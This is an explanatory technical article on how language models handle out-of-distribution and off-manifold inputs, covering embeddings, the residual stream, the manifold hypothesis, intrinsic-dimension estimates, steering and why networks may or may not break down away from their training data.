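# Out-of-distribution inputs to language models: what happens off the manifold of natural text

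## How text becomes points inside a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. It produces sentences, answers and computer code by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Its abilities come from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called *weights*, until the predictions fit a very large amount of human writing.

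An input is *out-of-distribution* when it is improbable under the distribution of the model's training data. Typing errors and scrambled sentences are everyday examples. Researchers also make much stranger inputs by directly changing the numbers inside the model. In experiments, models often keep producing fluent text on such inputs, despite a common intuition that they should collapse into repetition or behave chaotically. Explaining this takes some geometry, because a language model first turns text into lists of numbers, and each list is a point in a space.

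### From a phrase to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a teaching tool that shows each step of the computation in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model small enough to run in a web browser. One of its examples is the phrase "Data visualization empowers".

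The model first splits the phrase into *tokens*, the words or pieces of words it takes as input and produces as output. This phrase has four tokens: "Data", " visualization", " em" and "powers". The spaces are part of the tokens, and "empowers" is split in two because GPT-2's vocabulary, a fixed list of about 50,000 tokens, doesn't include the whole word.

The model's first step is then to look up each token's row in a large table, the embedding matrix. That row is a vector (list of numbers) called the token's *embedding*. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token. Gaperon, the Llama-style model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), uses 4,096 and has 32 layers. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the model would otherwise have little information about word order.

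From here on the model keeps one running vector for each token position and changes it by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream*. Every layer consists of an attention block and a feedforward block, and each block takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

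x_mid = x + Attention(X)

x_new = x_mid + Feedforward(x_mid)

Here x is the vector at one position, and X stands for the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The vector for one position at a given layer is called an *activation*. Any activation equals the starting embedding plus every update so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this formally, along with the consequence that blocks can pass information to one another only through the stream. The stream is therefore an obvious place to intervene, because a vector added at layer 10 becomes part of what every later block receives.

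The attention block moves information between positions. At each position, the model multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position j up to i, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It divides each dot product by the square root of the key's number of entries, then converts these scores into positive weights a_ij that sum to one. It uses the weights to compute a weighted average of the values, Σ a_ij v_j, and one more matrix converts the average back to the size of the stream. At "powers", for example, a large weight on " em" would let information about the first half of the word reach the second half. A layer runs several of these operations, called *heads*, in parallel; the original design had eight. Because no position can use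 information from later ones, only the last position has access to the whole phrase.

The feedforward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original design), applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Ferrando and colleagues describe the intermediate numbers as pattern detectors. Each one grows large when the incoming vector points in a particular direction, and its size determines how much of its own fixed vector the block adds to the stream.

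Normalisation is a smaller step, but it matters a lot for strange inputs. Vaswani and colleagues rescaled the vector after each block, whereas modern models rescale it before each block. The common method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Some models, including Llama 2, skip the subtraction. Before the learned scale and shift, the division places every vector on a sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of entries. Doubling an activation's *norm*, or length, therefore barely changes the next block's input. But the stream itself keeps its norm, so an update that would matter to an ordinary activation can be negligible when added to a very long one.

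After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If only three tokens existed, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws a token from this distribution, sometimes after sharpening it or discarding unlikely tokens. If it draws " users", the text becomes "Data visualization empowers users" and it runs the computation again.

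All of these operations work on any list of d numbers, and the program does not check whether a vector came from the embedding table. Barring numerical overflow, the softmax returns probabilities that add up to one, so even a meaningless vector produces a next token rather than an error. The model then converts that token to an ordinary embedding using the table, however unusual the original input was.

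### The manifold hypothesis

A *manifold* is a set of points that has a fixed number of dimensions and looks flat from close enough. A curled sheet of paper in a room is an example. A position in the room takes three numbers to specify, but a position on the sheet takes only two, and a small enough patch of the sheet looks flat however much the whole sheet bends. Two sheets that cut through each other do not form a manifold, because no patch around the line where they cross looks like a flat plane, however small.

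According to the manifold hypothesis, data "tend to lie near a low dimensional manifold" inside a space of many more dimensions (*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, 2013). For example, a picture with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions. But if pictures of a single object vary only in camera angle and lighting, a handful of numbers determine every pixel.

For text, the supporting argument starts from the rarity of meaningful strings. The textbook chapter *The Manifold Perspective on Representation Learning* gives the standard illustration, which is that a paragraph whose characters are chosen independently at random is very unlikely to be meaningful. Even four tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary allow more than six billion billion different strings, and English uses a minute share of them. But rarity alone does not show that meaningful text lies on a surface. Dust scattered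 through a room also fills almost none of the space, without lying on a two-dimensional sheet.

Machine-learning researchers therefore use the word "manifold" more loosely than mathematicians do. The data may lie only near the surface, the number of dimensions may vary from place to place, and the hypothesis may be about separate strings, even though a true surface is continuous. Researchers dispute whether text satisfies even a loose version, and the tests in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reject the hypothesis at ordinary tokens such as "Georgia" and "wins".

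It is therefore safer to use a definition that does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. A point is *off-manifold* if it lies away from the set of points that natural text produces in the space under discussion, whatever the shape of that set.

### Three spaces in which an input can be unusual

We need to specify which space we mean each time, because a language model represents text in several spaces before making a prediction, and the same text can be ordinary in one and very odd in another.

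The space of token strings contains every sequence that the vocabulary allows, including ones nobody would write, such as "Visualization data data empowers of". A user can choose a point in this space by typing a string. The model looks up each token's embedding in the same table whatever the string, so even in a strange string the individual embeddings are normal and only their combination is unusual.

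The embedding space contains every vector with the same number of entries as a token's embedding, and almost none of these vectors belong to a token. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) point out that the valid embeddings form a finite set, one per token, and they explore the space between them by mixing embeddings. For example, averaging the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" entry by entry gives a vector that belongs to no token. No typed text can put that vector at the model's input, so someone has to run the model's weights and feed the vector in directly.

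The space of activations contains every vector that could occupy the residual stream at a given layer. Researchers usually reach unusual points in this space by *steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. A common way to choose the vector is to average the activations over prompts that show some property, such as a formal tone, and subtract the average over prompts that lack it. Adding the difference v with strength λ changes an activation r to r + λv. Steering also requires control over the running model.

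Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, a steered activation matches no activation that any prompt produces. This means that someone with access to a model's weights can produce activations that someone limited to typing prompts cannot. Prompts form a countable set (a finite one, if their length has a limit), and each prompt yields one activation per position. The activations that prompts can reach are therefore isolated points in a continuous space, and the rest of that space consists of what Mishra and colleagues call holes. Shifting one of these points by a vector has probability zero of landing exactly on another. The proof treats the squared distance between the steered activation and a prompt's activation as an analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on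 a set of no volume, and finding one setting of the weights where the distance is above zero rules out the first case.

The theorem concerns only exact matches and assumes numbers of unlimited precision. Even an activation displaced by a millionth of its length would fall outside the reachable set, though nobody would expect so small a change to matter. It is more useful to ask how far steered activations are from the reachable set, and experiments by Mishra and colleagues partly answer this. On three small open models, they ran a search that tries every token in the vocabulary, position by position, until one reproduces a given activation. The search recovered the original prompt from unmodified activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they had it accept the nearest match at each position instead, it mostly recovered the original prompt. The steered activations were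 therefore outside the reachable set, but the nearest prompt of the same length was usually the original.

Mishra and colleagues call access *black-box* when a user can only send text and *white-box* when someone can alter the model's internals. Developers have white-box access to their own models, and so does anyone who downloads a model with published weights. A black-box user can still send a nonsense string, which may produce activations far from any that natural text produces. The points that natural text produces lie within the larger set that some string can reach, and that set is a vanishingly small part of the whole space. Mishra and colleagues use "manifold" for the reachable set. The definition above is stricter because it is based on natural text.

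### Improbable and off-manifold

An out-of-distribution input is improbable under the training distribution, whereas an off-manifold input is defined by its location. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) states its hypothesis about unfamiliar inputs in terms of their likelihood under the training distribution. In place of that likelihood, the experiments use the score of a small separate model trained to tell the test data from the training data. The score runs from 0.5, when the two are indistinguishable, to 1, when the model separates them perfectly.

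The sentence "The beekeeper mortgaged her second harmonica to the lighthouse" is out-of-distribution but, as far as one can tell, on the manifold in all three spaces. It has probably never occurred before, and a language model would give it a very low probability. But it is grammatical English, each of its tokens has a valid embedding, and there is no obvious reason for its activations to be far from those of other odd sentences.

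No training text could produce the vector halfway between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas", so its probability is zero and it is off-manifold in embedding space. It is also probably shorter than either embedding. If the two embeddings have equal norm and are at right angles, their average has about 71 per cent of that norm, although the normalisation step then removes much of the difference.

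So a vector that is off-manifold in embedding space is always out-of-distribution, but the reverse does not hold. Probability is also a poor measure of how far off-manifold such a vector is. A vector very close to "apples" and the midpoint both have zero probability, though we would expect a model to treat them quite differently.

### Coherent output, and what it depends on

Output is *coherent* if it reads as grammatical, connected text, whether or not it is true or fits the input. Its *fidelity* is how far it depends, in the right way, on the content of the input. Output can easily have one without much of the other. If a user asks for the capital of Norway, "Spring is a fine time to visit the coast, and many families do" is coherent but has no fidelity to the question, while "Oslo Oslo Oslo Oslo" has some fidelity but little coherence. An experiment that only checks whether the output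 reads well measures coherence but not fidelity.

A model can produce coherent output after an off-manifold input in at least three ways, which imply very different things about the model. For example, an experimenter might take the request "Suggest a dessert made with apples" and replace the embedding of "apples" with a vector that belongs to no token.

A *correction* is a coherent response that matches what a nearby natural input would have produced. The replacement vector lies close to "apples", and the model suggests apple crumble, as it would have with the word intact. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the layers funnel disturbed activations towards regions that give coherent text, which could produce such responses.

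A *default output* is a coherent response close to what the model would produce without access to the input. Here the model writes "I'd be happy to help! What would you like to cook?", and it writes much the same for any other replacement vector. The idea comes from Kang and colleagues, who studied classifiers of images and text and other simple predictors. As inputs grew stranger, the outputs of these networks tended to drift towards the single answer that would minimise average training error if it were given for every input. For a classifier trained on 70 per cent cat pictures and 30 per cent dog pictures, that answer is "70 per cent cat, 30 per cent dog".

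If a language model ignores its input entirely, its best guess at the next token is how often each token occurs in the training text, and sampling repeatedly from those frequencies produces incoherent text. For its default output to be coherent, a model that has lost the user's request must still be able to use its own earlier output, so that each new word follows from the ones before it.

An *informative response* is a coherent response that varies systematically with the off-manifold point. As the experimenter moves the vector from "apples" towards "bananas", the suggestion changes from apple crumble to a mixed fruit tart to banana bread, and the tart appears over the same part of the path each time. Marro and colleagues report this kind of behaviour in real models, which treat points between the two words as a distinct fruit. Fidelity is harder to define here because a vector that corresponds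 to no word has no agreed content for the output to match.

A single output rarely shows which of the three has occurred. Apple crumble could be a correction, but it is a default output if the model also suggests it when the fruit is missing. To tell the three apart, an experimenter has to compare the response with the responses to the nearest natural input, a blank, and several other nearby points.

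## Whether natural text forms a manifold

Token strings cannot form a smooth surface, because no string lies halfway between "cat" and "cap". Embedding space has room for such a surface, but the only points in it that correspond to tokens are the rows of the embedding matrix, about 50,000 of them in GPT-2. A finite set of separate points is technically a manifold with zero dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) extend this argument to activations in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. A model turns finitely many strings into finitely many activations, so their true dimension is zero at every layer.

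Researchers who speak of a manifold of language usually mean only that the points look like a sample from a smooth surface with few dimensions. This claim is empty without a limit on how sharply the surface can bend, because a smooth curve that twists enough can pass through any 50,000 points. The limit is usually placed on the *reach*, the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the surface has only one nearest point on it. The reach is small if the surface bends tightly or if two sheets of it pass close to each other.

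### Estimating dimension by counting neighbours

Suppose that points lie evenly over a flat sheet and that 10 of them are within distance 1 of a chosen point. Within distance 2 there will be about 40, because the area of a disc grows with the square of its radius. Had the points filled a solid block instead, there would be about 80. In general the number of neighbours N(r) grows like r^d, where d is the dimension, so two counts are enough for an estimate:

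d = log(N(r₂) / N(r₁)) / log(r₂ / r₁)

For the sheet this gives log 4 / log 2 = 2. If doubling the radius had raised the count from 10 to 320, the estimate would be log 32 / log 2 = 5. On a plot of count against radius with both axes logarithmic, d is the slope of the line. This number is called the *intrinsic dimension*. It does not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space, so a sheet rolled up in a thousand-dimensional space still gives 2, provided the radii are small compared with the bends.

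The formal definition takes the limit as the radius shrinks to zero. A finite sample doesn't allow this, because below a certain radius there are no neighbours to count. Every estimate therefore describes the data at a scale the researcher chooses.

Most work on language models estimates dimension by fixing the number of neighbours and comparing their distances. The TwoNN estimator uses the distances to the first and second nearest neighbours, while GRIDE can use more remote pairs, such as the 64th and the 128th. If the number of neighbours doubles between two radii, the ratio of the radii is about 2^(1/d), where d is the dimension. This ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in twenty and 1.007 in a hundred. High estimates therefore depend on differences of under one per cent between distances and are not very reliable. Schulte and Rügamer tested the standard estimators on artificial surfaces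 of known dimension and found that the estimates were too low, by an amount that grew drastically as the true dimension rose.

### The test on token embeddings

*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, by Michael Robinson, Sourya Dey and Tony Chiang, uses neighbour counts in a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the embeddings around a given token look like a sample from a manifold whose reach exceeds a chosen value. If so, the logarithm of the number of neighbours within a radius should rise linearly with the logarithm of that radius. The test rejects the hypothesis at that token if the slope changes significantly at the 0.001 level.

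However, the slope can change even when the data form a manifold. The poster for *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* illustrates this with a long, narrow strip. If the strip has width 1, a disc of radius 0.1 fits inside it, and doubling the radius quadruples the area, so the slope is 2. A disc of radius 10 sticks out on both sides and covers about 20 units of the strip's area. Doubling that radius only doubles the covered area, so the slope is 1. The strip looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from a distance, and data might behave similarly if they combine a few meaningful directions with small variations.

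The paper allows for such cases with a more general null hypothesis, the *fiber bundle*, which is a space with a smooth map onto a simpler base space. The small-scale part (the fiber) has the same form above every point of the base. In the strip, the base is the long direction and the fibers are the short cross-sections. The paper's first theorem implies that in a fiber bundle the slope can only fall as the radius grows, so a significant rise rejects the fiber bundle as well as the manifold. The test checks for a rise at small radii and at larger radii separately.

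Robinson and colleagues ran the test on every token of four open models: GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B, and Llemma 7B, a mathematics model with the same token set as Mistral.

| Model | Tokens tested | Manifold rejected | Fiber bundle rejected (small / larger radius) | Median dimension (small / larger radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
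| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

A rejection means that the token's neighbourhood does not fit a smooth surface with the assumed reach. The surface may have a singularity there, such as a sharp point or a pinch, or it may bend more than the test allows, and the test cannot distinguish these cases. The researchers chose the assumed reach by judgement, after inspecting the growth curves of a random sample of tokens. A failure to reject is even less informative, because a neighbourhood can pass the test without being a manifold.

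One suggested cause of singularities is that some tokens have more than one meaning. Several of the tokens that fail the fiber-bundle test are words with two roles, such as "affect" and "monitor", and two sheets of related words might meet at such a token. This explanation is plausible but post hoc, and it does not obviously fit many other tokens on the lists, such as "Malaysian" and "donor".

Robinson and colleagues reject the null hypothesis for between 0.10 and 0.14 per cent of each vocabulary, which does not really support their statement that it "is frequently rejected". A test at the one-in-a-thousand level would reject about 50 of 50,000 tokens by chance even if the hypothesis held at all of them. The paper describes its smallest p-values as accounting for multiple testing but does not set out the correction beside them. If the p-values it lists for individual tokens are uncorrected,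 a strict (Bonferroni) correction at the 5 per cent level leaves seven rejections in total: two in GPT-2, three in Llemma and one in each of the other two models. That is still enough to reject a smooth surface for all four models, since a manifold has to be smooth everywhere, but the proven exceptions would be very rare.

The paper's second argument is that the estimated dimension varies too much from token to token for the whole set to be one manifold. For GPT-2, a quarter of the small-radius estimates are 20 or lower and a quarter are 531 or higher. *Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis* (Dey, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) had already described the embeddings as a *stratified* manifold, one assembled from pieces of different dimensions. I would be careful with the largest estimates, though, because a slope of 4,096, the median for Llemma, would take the count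 from one token to the entire vocabulary while the radius grew by a quarter of one per cent.

The paper also concludes that prompts containing irregular tokens should get less stable responses. It supports this with a theorem that, under certain conditions, singularities among the embeddings persist into the output of a typical transformer. For Mistral, the conditions hold with at least 97 output tokens. For GPT-2, they fail under the small-radius estimate of dimension, which would require 1,038 output tokens when the model's context window holds only 1,024. The theorem does not establish that responses are less stable, because a singularity can persist into the output without any small change in the prompt causing a large change in the response. The researchers did not measure whether responses vary more near irregular tokens.

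### Low-dimensional structure in activations

The evidence for a thin structure is better in the layers after the embeddings. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token chunks and ran them through a GPT-2 model with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per activation. For each chunk, they recorded the last token's activation after every layer, which gives a path through the space. The paths clustered around a common route instead of spreading out in all directions.

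Sarfati and colleagues ranked the directions at each layer by how much the activations varied along them. To find out how many dimensions mattered, they kept only the top K directions after every layer and compared the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones. With 256 directions, the discrepancy was about 10 per cent of the typical discrepancy between unrelated inputs. The important directions rotated gradually from layer to layer, so no single set of 256 would have worked for the whole model. The researchers conclude that the paths follow a curved manifold of about 256 dimensions.

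They could also predict later activations from earlier ones with a rotation and a stretch, plus random noise whose variance grew exponentially with depth. The same pattern held in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, apart from anomalies in the first and last layers. It disappeared in a GPT-2 with random weights, where the paths ran straight and nearly parallel, so the pattern must come from training. But the noise was about equally large in every direction, so if the activations form a surface, it is thick.

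Estimates based on neighbours are much smaller. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the dimension peaks at about 19 to 22 in each of six models, whose activations have between 768 and 2,048 entries. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025), most estimates fall between 5 and 38. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports values orders of magnitude below the dimension of the full activation space in every model tested, with a peak in the middle layers.

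The figures of 20 and 256 are compatible. Sarfati and colleagues counted straight directions, whereas neighbour-based methods measure dimension along the curves. For example, one number gives a position along the wire of a coiled spring, but the spring as a whole occupies three straight directions. As *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) notes, measures of dimension quantify different properties and need not agree.

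The neighbour-based numbers are harder to interpret. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) uses 10,000 passages from Wikipedia, each cut off at a noun, and varies the number of different final nouns. Activations for the same noun cluster together, so the estimate depends on whether the neighbourhood extends beyond the cluster. With 100 nouns and 100 passages for each, the 64 nearest neighbours of a point can all share its noun, in which case the estimate describes how activations for one noun vary with context. Among the 256 nearest neighbours, at least 61 per cent must end in other nouns, so the estimate describes how activations for different nouns are arranged.

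The choice of sample can reverse a result. In ordinary text from the same source, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer. With 25 different words from each class and 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimate. The peak in the middle layers was more robust and appeared at both scales. This suggests many small clouds, one per word, arranged in a larger cloud, although the small clouds partly merge in the last layers.

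Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection. A neural network layer can stretch distances only up to some fixed factor, and such a map cannot raise the dimension of a set. Yet estimates of dimension rise through the early layers of almost every network studied, so they cannot be tracking the true dimension. This argument is strongest for image networks. Studies of language models usually follow the last token's activation, whose dimension could rise because attention adds information from other positions at each layer, even though the dimension of all the positions taken together cannot.

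Their measurements suggest another explanation for the rise. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, activations from different prompts moved apart in the early layers, and the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. That pushes the ratio of the distances towards 1, which raises the estimated dimension. The estimates also rose and fell with a measure of how evenly the variation spreads over linear directions. The low estimates are therefore decent evidence that activations concentrate in a small part of the space, but they only weakly support the claim that activations lie on a surface with exactly 20 dimensions.

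### A separate point for every prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that with probability one, any two different prompts give different activations at the last token. If activations often coincided, the set of natural points would be simpler than the set of prompts. The theorem covers transformers with a finite vocabulary, a limited prompt length and smooth components, and it assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution and that training takes finitely many steps of gradient descent.

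The proof considers the squared distance between the activations of two prompts and uses the same property of analytic functions that Mishra and colleagues later used for steering. Because of this property, Nikolaou and colleagues only had to construct one setting of the weights that separates the prompts to show that random initial weights avoid a collision with probability one. If the prompts differ at an early token, for instance, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to that token. A training step could still produce a collision if it mapped a whole region of possible weights onto the colliding ones, but they prove that gradient descent does not do this. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the result holds for all of them at once.

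Exceptions have to be constructed deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings, which makes them interchangeable, or by rounding the weights to a few bits, which breaks the assumption of smoothness. In practice, the researchers found no collisions, defined as activations within 0.000001 of each other, in about 5 billion comparisons between 100,000 prompts. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

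The theorem can't be used to tell whether a prompt makes sense. Random strings get their own points just as sentences do, and two prompts with the same meaning get different points. But it does make precise the sense in which "manifold" is an idealisation. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, which allows about 10^4,814 strings of full length, each with its own activation. Natural text makes up a small share of these strings, and its activations are still separate points. A smooth surface through them is an approximation that is useful at coarse scales but meaningless at the scale of individual points.

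### Measuring distance without a surface

Without an exact surface, researchers can't measure an exact distance from it, so they use substitutes such as local density. They collect activations from a large amount of natural text at the same layer and measure how far a new point is from, say, its tenth nearest neighbour in the collection. A large distance means the point is in a sparse region.

Another is reconstruction error. A compression method fitted to natural activations reduces the new activation to a few numbers and then restores it, and the error is the distance between the original and the restored version. The simplest method keeps only the top K directions of variation. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that express an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, can also be used.

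The third substitute is probability under a learned model of activations. The simplest such model is a Gaussian distribution, which can have a different spread in each direction. A point's probability under it depends on how many standard deviations the point is from the average. Generative models of activations can represent more complicated shapes.

These measures can rank the same two points in opposite orders. Suppose 1,000 natural points lie in a plane, centred on the origin, with a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. Point P is at (50, 0) and point Q is at (0, 1). The nearest natural point is typically about 18 units from P and slightly under 1 unit from Q, so local density ranks P as much stranger. But if the compression keeps only the horizontal direction, P has no reconstruction error and Q has an error of 1. The Gaussian model also ranks Q as stranger, because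 Q is 10 standard deviations from the mean and P is only 5.

Steering can produce points like P. The usual steering vector is a difference between averages of natural activations, so it lies in any flat subspace through the origin that contains those activations. Adding any amount of it to a natural activation gives a point in the same subspace, so the reconstruction error stays at zero. But as the steering gets stronger, the distance to the nearest natural activation eventually grows without limit. Even so, the nearest-match search by Mishra and colleagues recovered roughly the original prompt when the steering was strong.

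Researchers have directly observed two measures giving different results on random text. Sarfati and colleagues fed GPT-2 strings of randomly chosen tokens and found that their paths clustered around a route close to that of the *Walden* chunks. Much of this gibberish would pass as nearly natural if judged by its distance from the usual route. But a simple linear classifier could separate the two kinds of path at every layer, so they occupy different regions despite being close together. The classifier had the advantage of being fitted to examples of both kinds, but this also means it may miss kinds of strange input that were not among its examples. The other measures need only natural text.

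## The argument that a network breaks down away from its training data

The expectation that off-manifold input should wreck a language model comes from a wider belief about neural networks. Kang and colleagues describe the conventional view as being that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and are often confidently wrong about them. Applied to text, the argument has four premises:

1. Natural text fills a tiny part of the space of points that a model can process.
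2. Training constrains the model's behaviour only in that part.
3. Everywhere else, the model's behaviour is arbitrary.
4. Arbitrary behaviour takes the form of collapse or chaos.

The premises get weaker as the list goes on. To test the last one, we need exact definitions of "collapse" and "chaos", because people use both words loosely.

### What counts as collapse or chaos

*Collapse* is output that degenerates into repetition, a stuck token or word salad. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) counts a passage as degenerate if a string of at least 10 characters occurs at least five times in a row and the repeated part makes up at least 5 per cent of the output. A program can check for this kind of repetition. The check catches loops and stuck tokens but misses word salad, which need not repeat anything. An experimenter can detect word salad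 using *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, computed with a second, undisturbed model. Perplexity alone would miss loops, because the twentieth copy of a phrase is easy to predict.

*Chaos* concerns how output changes when the input changes, so no single output can show it. Physicists call a system chaotic if it stays within bounds while two almost identical starting states move apart exponentially. If the initial difference is δ(0), the difference after t steps is roughly

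‖δ(t)‖ ≈ ‖δ(0)‖ e^(λt)

The number λ is the largest *Lyapunov exponent*, and chaos requires it to be positive. With λ = 0.1 per token, a difference of one millionth grows to about 1 after 138 tokens. If λ is negative, the difference shrinks toward zero.

The definition is harder to apply to text. Programs usually draw tokens at random, so two runs can differ without any disturbance, and a fair comparison has to use the same random numbers in both or always take the most probable token. Tokens are also discrete, so a tiny disturbance may leave the text identical for a hundred tokens and then change which of two closely matched candidates is chosen, after which the texts diverge abruptly. Even then, they may differ only in wording. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) discusses measures of distance that are zero for paraphrases. Under such a measure, only changes in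 meaning would count as chaos.

Chaos defined this way is compatible with coherence. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) added small random vectors of fixed length to the embeddings of a prompt and followed the model's activations as it generated its answer. The paths moved apart in sudden jumps but stayed within a bounded region. Their starting points were very close to ordinary prompts, so this sensitivity is not peculiar to strange inputs. It would be a sign of breakdown off the manifold only if it were much stronger there.

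### How much the training data settle

Natural text clearly fills only a tiny part of the space of token strings or embeddings, but much the same is true of data that networks handle well. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost surely falls outside the *convex hull* of the dataset, which is the set of all weighted averages of its points. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in even one direction, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has very many directions. Networks nevertheless often do well on these new samples.

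The hull also fails as a test because the hull of the embedding table contains points that no text can produce, such as the midpoint between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". So we can't infer that a model will fail on an input just because natural text occupies a small volume or because the input lies outside the training data.

The premise that training constrains a network only near its data has better support, because many different networks can fit the same examples. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the training examples are the point (1, 0) with target 1 and the point (2, 0) with target 2. Any model with w₁ = 1 fits both perfectly. At the point (0, 1) its output is w₂, which could be any number. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) uses the same lack of constraint to prove that weights with the lowest possible training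 error can still give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere.

However, training does not pick w₂ at random. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the error, and w₂ has no effect because x₂ is zero in both examples. It therefore keeps its starting value, which is normally small. If training includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, w₂ moves towards zero. The output at (0, 1) is therefore small and fairly predictable. The starting weights, the architecture and the training procedure narrow down the behaviour that the data leave open.

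In language models, the influence of the training data seems to fade gradually as examples become rarer. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models that differed only in their random seeds. The models came to agree sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens than on rare ones, which suggests that chance has more influence where there are fewer examples. This supports the premise only indirectly, since even the rare tokens occur in the training text.

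### Confidence that grows with distance

The best-known result about behaviour far from the training data concerns classifiers, networks that choose among a fixed list of classes. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks whose non-linear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 1.

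The proof relies on the shape of these networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region the score for class k is a linear function plus a constant:

f_k(x) = V_k · x + a_k

A straight line leading away from the origin can't re-enter a region after leaving it, because the regions are convex. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually reach one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between any two class scores changes at a constant rate with distance, and the softmax turns a growing gap into a confidence approaching 1. The theorem assumes that no region gives two classes identical linear parts, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

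For two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap s between their scores and equals 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Suppose the gap is 0.5 at an input x, and the constants are zero. The confidence is then 0.62, not much better than chance. At the input 10x, the gap is 5 and the confidence is 0.99, although multiplying the input by ten adds no evidence about the class.

The result changes if the network first normalises its input. LayerNorm divides the input by its standard deviation, which also grows tenfold when the input does, so the factor cancels.

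| Input | Gap, no normalisation | Confidence | Gap, input normalised | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 10x | 5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 100x | 50 | above 0.999999 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

In practice, programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only for very short vectors.

Ziomek and colleagues proved a related result for fully connected networks of infinite width, trained to convergence. A single LayerNorm anywhere in such a network bounds its average output (over random starting weights), however far the input is from the training data. Without one, some datasets make the output grow without limit. They also trained networks with two layers of 128 units on simple curves. Those without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data indefinitely, while those with a LayerNorm soon levelled off. Neither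 the theorem nor the experiment shows that the output levels off at a sensible value.

Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, but its smoothness does not reliably limit a network's output. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small GELU networks without normalisation to compute x² between −3 and 3. In 14 of 15 cases, the output grew without limit in both directions outside that range. In a transformer, then, the limit on the output has to come from the normalisation.

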